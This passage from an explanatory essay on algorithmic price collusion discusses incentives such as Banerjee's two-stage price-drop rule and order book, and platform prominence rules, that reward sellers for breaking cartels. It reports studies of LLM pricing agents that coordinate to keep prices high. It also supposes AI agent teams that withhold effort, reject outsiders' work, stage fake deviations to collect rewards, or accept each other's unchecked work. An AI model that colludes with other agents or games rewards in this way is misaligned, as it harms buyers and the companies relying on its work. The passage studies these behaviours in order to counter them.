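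Both statements can be true, but of different agents. Leniency can make an agent fear being reported only if the agent knows that it is coordinating, believes that others could report it and treats their decisions as separate from its own. The owners of two petrol stations would meet these conditions if matching prices were an offence. The agents that Tran and Yu trained to hold a fixed high price without reacting to their rivals would probably not meet even the first, and copies that expect to choose alike would not meet the last. Tacit coordination often makes these conditions harder to meet, so there seems little reason to expect leniency to work especially well against it.

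The details of Idowu and colleagues' proposal may explain the optimism. The operator first detects a suspicious pattern, then gives immunity to the first agent that breaks away from it and hands over its logs. Detection raises the authority's chance of winning its case without a report, which can be enough to make ordinary players race to report even if their reports add nothing to the case. Much of the pressure to report would come from detection, and that pressure would be just as strong against an explicit cartel.

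The worked example in their paper, a pricing rule by Banerjee, also requires no confession. The rule guarantees revenue to the first seller to cut its price, so a seller can defect without knowing that it was part of any coordination.

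## Offers that reward a deviation and need no confession

Anyone who records prices can see a seller cut its price. A platform or a large buyer can therefore reward the cut without asking the seller what it knew or whether it had agreed to anything. If sellers keep their prices high only because they expect rivals to retaliate against a cut, the reward only has to protect the seller that cuts its price from losses due to retaliation.

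Banerjee (2023), in *A Mechanism for Destabilizing Cartels*, proposed such a rule for online marketplaces, called a two-stage price drop rule. When a seller cuts its price, the platform makes up that seller's lost revenue, but only if other sellers then cut their prices too.

In his example, sellers A and B would charge $5 and $5.50 if they competed, but they have colluded on $8 and $8.50. A cuts its price to $6, sells 20 units and takes in $120. B retaliates by charging $5.50. A matches that price but sells only 10 units, for $55. The platform then pays A an extra $6.50 per unit, which brings A's revenue back to $120. A makes more profit than it did before B retaliated, because it produces only half as many units.

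A could abuse the rule by selling only one unit and letting the platform pay nearly all of the $120. Once the retaliation is under way, A must therefore keep its price within the range the retaliating sellers charged in the previous period, where it is likely to sell a reasonable amount. It also may not sell more than the 20 units it sold when it first cut its price.

The rule makes a seller's patience irrelevant. In the basic cartel model, a patient firm stayed loyal because undercutting earned it η for only one period. With the guarantee, it earns at least η in every period, and it stays loyal only if

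1/(1 − δ) ≥ η/(1 − δ).

This is never true, because η is greater than 1.

### Why the platform may never have to pay

No seller wants to keep charging $8 while a rival makes the first cut and secures the guarantee, so each cuts its price as soon as it can. Prices fall straight to the competitive level. No seller gains by cutting further, so there is no second round of cuts and the platform owes nothing. The sellers race each other much as leniency applicants do, but they race to cut prices rather than to confess.

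This works only if sellers believe the platform would pay. The platform may have no reason to keep its promise once a seller has deviated, so Banerjee assumes it can commit in advance. His proof also covers only cartels that keep one set of prices until somebody deviates. He argues that real cartels mostly do this, partly because changing the agreed prices would require more communication and leave more records. Pricing agents that simply follow each other's prices could change them without that extra communication or those records.

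Sellers might also fake a deviation by making two tiny price cuts and sharing the payments. Banerjee replies that no court would enforce an agreement to share, so the seller that received the money would keep it. But cartels already enforce their agreements without courts, and the other members could punish a seller that refused to share as they punish one that undercuts them.

Platforms may not want to use the rule, because many take a percentage of sales and can profit from high prices. Banerjee suggests that regulators could require it. Sellers could also punish a rival on another website, where the first platform's guarantee does not apply, so he proposes that platforms adopt the rule jointly and count price cuts on any of them as retaliation.

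A large buyer has a clearer interest in breaking the cartel. In Banerjee's version for direct sales of identical goods, the buyer promises to keep buying from the first seller that expands its output, at the price in the period when that seller expanded. Even if the buyer has to keep this promise, it pays less than the cartel price.

### Rewarding a price cut with customers

In May 2026, Banerjee tested a different reward, in which a seller that cuts its price wins a block of orders. It works like this:

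1. An operator, either the marketplace or an independent company, collects commitments from buyers who make up half of the market. They agree to buy for five periods from a seller whose price is low enough.
2. The operator averages the posted prices from the last ten periods. To qualify, a seller must charge at least 0.24 less than this average, in a market where each unit costs 1 to make.
3. The lowest qualifying seller wins the committed buyers, known as the order book, at the price it offered.
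4. For five periods, it serves these buyers at that fixed price, whatever its rivals charge. The sellers compete as usual for everyone else, and nobody can win another order book until this one expires.

The effect on profits follows from the demand formula in Banerjee's simulations. Suppose two sellers each charge 1.79, then one cuts its price to 1.55 and the other retaliates with 1.47. The table shows what the seller that cut first earns per period.

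| | Without the order book | With the order book |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.79 | 0.324 | 0.324 |
| It cuts its price to 1.55 | 0.354 | 0.452 |
| Its rival retaliates with 1.47 | 0.217 | 0.383 |

With the order book, the seller gains from cutting its price despite retaliation, which would otherwise leave it a third worse off than if it had never cut. Part of the gain comes from extra demand, because the committed buyers always buy, while some ordinary shoppers buy nothing.

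Banerjee tested the mechanism on sellers that used deep Q-networks, a version of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates how profitable each move is. In 100 paired runs, he trained two sellers for a million periods with the order book and two without it. The sellers could learn about the order book only through its effect on their profits. It reduced the average final price from 11.75% above the competitive level to 6.23% above, which closed about 47% of the gap. When one seller had costs of 1.0 and the other 1.2, the order book reduced the excess from 8.07% to 5.19% and closed 35.6% of the gap.

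These sellers had the order book from the start of training, so the experiment does not show whether it could break up coordination they had already learned. The order book also needed a large share of demand to be committed. When only 10% or 20% was committed, average prices were slightly higher than with no order book, though the increases could have been due to chance. Even a 50% share did not help if the commitment lasted only one period.

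### Tracing the effect to punishment

Banerjee also forced sellers to deviate, to find out why prices had fallen. He started each trained pair at a high price, made one seller cut its price just enough to qualify, and then let both choose freely. He compared that seller's profits with its profits from the same starting price without the forced cut. He ran 800 tests with the order book and 800 without it, using four starting prices and forcing each seller in turn. The table shows the average effect of the cut on the seller's profit, with later profits discounted.

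| | Without the order book | With the order book |
|---|---|---|
| In the period of the cut | +0.04 | +0.15 |
| In later periods | −0.29 | +0.41 |
| Total | −0.25 | +0.57 |

Without the order book, a price cut brought a small immediate gain and a much larger loss later, as expected if the rival punishes the cut. With the order book, the cut brought a later gain instead of a loss. That gain includes profits from the committed buyers, so the rival may have retaliated just as hard as before, but its retaliation no longer made the cut unprofitable on average.

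### Steering shoppers to the seller that cuts its price

A marketplace can also reward a price cut by showing the seller to more shoppers. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) compares two ways of doing this. The simpler is to show only the cheapest products. A cartel can adapt by charging somewhat less for the products that remain visible, and in the paper's model shoppers lose more from the reduced choice than they gain from lower prices.

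Under the other rule, dynamic price-directed prominence, a seller that wins the display keeps it unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. In theory, a large enough margin makes collusion impossible, however patient the sellers are. A seller whose price is no higher than the margin can keep every shopper indefinitely, because prices cannot be negative and so no rival can undercut it by enough. If doing so would earn it at least 1/n of an n-member cartel's joint profit, each member would demand more than an equal share to stay loyal, and the cartel would not have enough profit to satisfy them all.

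Johnson and colleagues tested both rules on pairs of Q-learning sellers. When the platform did not intervene, the sellers charged 1.68 on average, compared with a competitive price of 1.47. Showing every shopper only one product, usually the cheapest, lowered prices by 7% but left shoppers about 7% worse off. The dynamic rule, applied to 96% of shoppers, lowered prices by about 18% and left shoppers 25% better off. Prices under the dynamic rule fell below the original competitive level because the sellers were also competing to be displayed.

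Applying the dynamic rule to all shoppers made it much less effective. A hidden seller then sold nothing over a wide range of prices, so it had little feedback to learn from. In another version, where the sellers could see which of them held the display, the benefit to shoppers rose to as much as 50%.

Banerjee argues that the order book has several advantages over steering. It leaves every product on display, and an independent company could run it for a fee without the marketplace's help. It also works better when sellers have different costs, because under steering a seller can win the display through low costs alone, without ever having deviated. But a marketplace can introduce steering by itself, while the order book requires a large share of buyers to commit in advance.

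Steering may also reduce the marketplace's income. In one of Johnson and colleagues' examples, a platform paid by commission would break even only if each 1% improvement for shoppers attracted about 2% more of them. In another, 0.3% more would be enough.

### Would LLM sellers take the reward?

Neither Banerjee nor Johnson and colleagues tested LLM agents, and Keppo and colleagues note that earlier proposals for platforms were aimed at Q-learning. But some evidence suggests that LLM sellers would respond to protection from a price war. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fish and colleagues rewound finished simulations to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war. The agent then set significantly higher prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager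 and colleagues, 2026) also notes that LLM sellers may pass up a profitable price cut because they expect it to lower their rival's future prices.

That fear of retaliation may often be mistaken, since Tran and Yu found that LLM agents rarely retaliated. A guarantee could still reassure such agents, and it would cost the platform little because it would rarely have to pay.

Garra's experiments with DeepSeek-V3.1 suggest that changing what agents earn works better than warning them. A warning in the prompt reduced prices but left them above the competitive level. Deducting the damages a colluding seller could expect to pay brought prices close to that level. However, Garra tested a penalty for high prices, not a reward for cutting them.

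### What the sponsor has to see and control

Whoever offers the reward must be able to see the deviation. Prices on a marketplace are public, but the fragrance producers negotiated with Unilever in private, so an outside authority would not have known about a discount from one of them. Unilever would have known and could have sponsored a reward itself. It would also have had a reason to keep the discount secret from the other producers, following a principle that Banerjee takes from Marx and colleagues and calls "help the cheater".

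The sponsor also needs a benchmark for uncoordinated behaviour, so that it doesn't reward an ordinary price cut as a deviation. Banerjee's rules compare a seller's price with earlier prices, but prices also fall during promotions or when supplies become cheaper. He suggests ignoring small cuts, or letting sellers tell the platform in advance that they intend to cheat. The second option would resemble a leniency application.

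Some price cuts are part of a high-price pattern. When Bichler and colleagues paired two LLM sellers that received different information, one set a very high price and the other learned to charge a little less. The first seller sometimes cut its price briefly to win customers before raising it again. The researchers call this "anchor-and-harvest". A platform that rewarded every large cut could pay a seller for a cut it would have made anyway.

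Sellers could also manipulate a benchmark based on their own prices. If they charged 2.00 for ten periods, one of them could win the order book by cutting its price to 1.76, still far above the competitive price of 1.47. The winner would at least have to serve half the market at 1.76 for five periods. Under the two-stage rule, the sellers could fake a deviation and collect cash without giving buyers a meaningful discount.

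Finally, the sponsor has to control enough of what the deviator could lose. A marketplace can compensate a seller for a price war on its own site, but it may not be able to cover the losses that rivals inflict elsewhere. A company that runs a group of AI agents often has more control, because it can decide which agent gets the next task and which agents work together.

### Withheld effort and refused outsiders

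Price cuts are unusually easy to reward. Suppose instead that a group of AI agents writes software for a company, and all work slowly so that none makes the others look bad. An agent that worked harder would be deviating, but the company sees only its output, which also depends on how difficult the task was. The company has no equivalent of a competitive price to compare that output with. Past output is a poor benchmark because the agents were already working slowly when they produced it.

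A bonus for beating past output would give the agents a reason to slow down first and then improve. The company could set a better benchmark by giving some of the same tasks to agents outside the group, if those agents were not holding back too. Protecting an agent that deviates might be easier. If the others refused to help it, the company could assign it new partners or guarantee it work for a while, much as the order book guarantees a seller customers.

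Suppose the agents refuse to work with outsiders, for example by rejecting any contribution from an agent that runs on a different model. The company could check its logs to see when one of them accepted an outsider's work. To find a benchmark, it could submit the same work with and without the author's identity and compare how often the agents accepted it. An agent could still stage a deviation to collect the reward, either by accepting one trivial contribution or by approving work it should have rejected.

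The Toys "R" Us boycott had a similar structure. Selling to the warehouse clubs was a visible deviation, since toymakers could see each other's products on the shelves. But a sponsor might have had to replace a toymaker's lost orders from Toys "R" Us, and few could have afforded that.

### When agents do not fear punishment

A guarantee against retaliation has no effect on agents that never feared retaliation. Two copies of a model may keep their prices high because each expects the other to make the same choice. If both cut prices at the same time, neither makes a second cut in response, so Banerjee's two-stage rule pays neither of them. Perfect copies can never trigger the payment, and they still prefer a joint high price to a joint low one.

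Agents that match imperfectly may ignore the offer too. The guarantee secures η per period for an agent that cuts its price alone, but if both cut, each earns only α. Because the guarantee makes the future irrelevant, agents face the same choice in every period as in a single round. The similarity threshold that Kundu and colleagues derived therefore still applies, and coordination based on similarity survives.

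The order book does slightly better because one seller wins it even when both cut their prices together. In the earlier example, if both copies dropped from 1.79 to 1.55, each would have an even chance of winning and would expect to earn about 0.265 per period while the order book lasted, which is still less than the 0.324 each earns at the high price. Opening the offer to only one copy would prevent them from cutting together, but that copy might refuse it, as it might refuse leniency.

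Banerjee treats similarity between sellers as a separate problem and did not test the order book on similar sellers. His sellers learned from the profits from their own moves, and early in training they chose most moves at random. An agent that no longer experiments might never discover the reward. Some of Tran and Yu's agents passed up profitable price cuts, and an operator would have to explain the offer to agents like these or retrain them.

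Coordination can also outlast the incentive that started it. Cahyono's agents often kept accepting each other's unchecked work after the experimenter told them the rewards had stopped. They behaved properly once they could send complete logs and follow the rule, without any reward for deviating.

Adding a seller that does not share the others' habits may therefore work better than rewarding one of them for deviating. Differences between agents lowered the high prices in Keppo and colleagues' experiments. The most effective of Garra's three interventions was adding a seller that set its prices at random, which pushed the LLM sellers' prices below the market's competitive benchmark.
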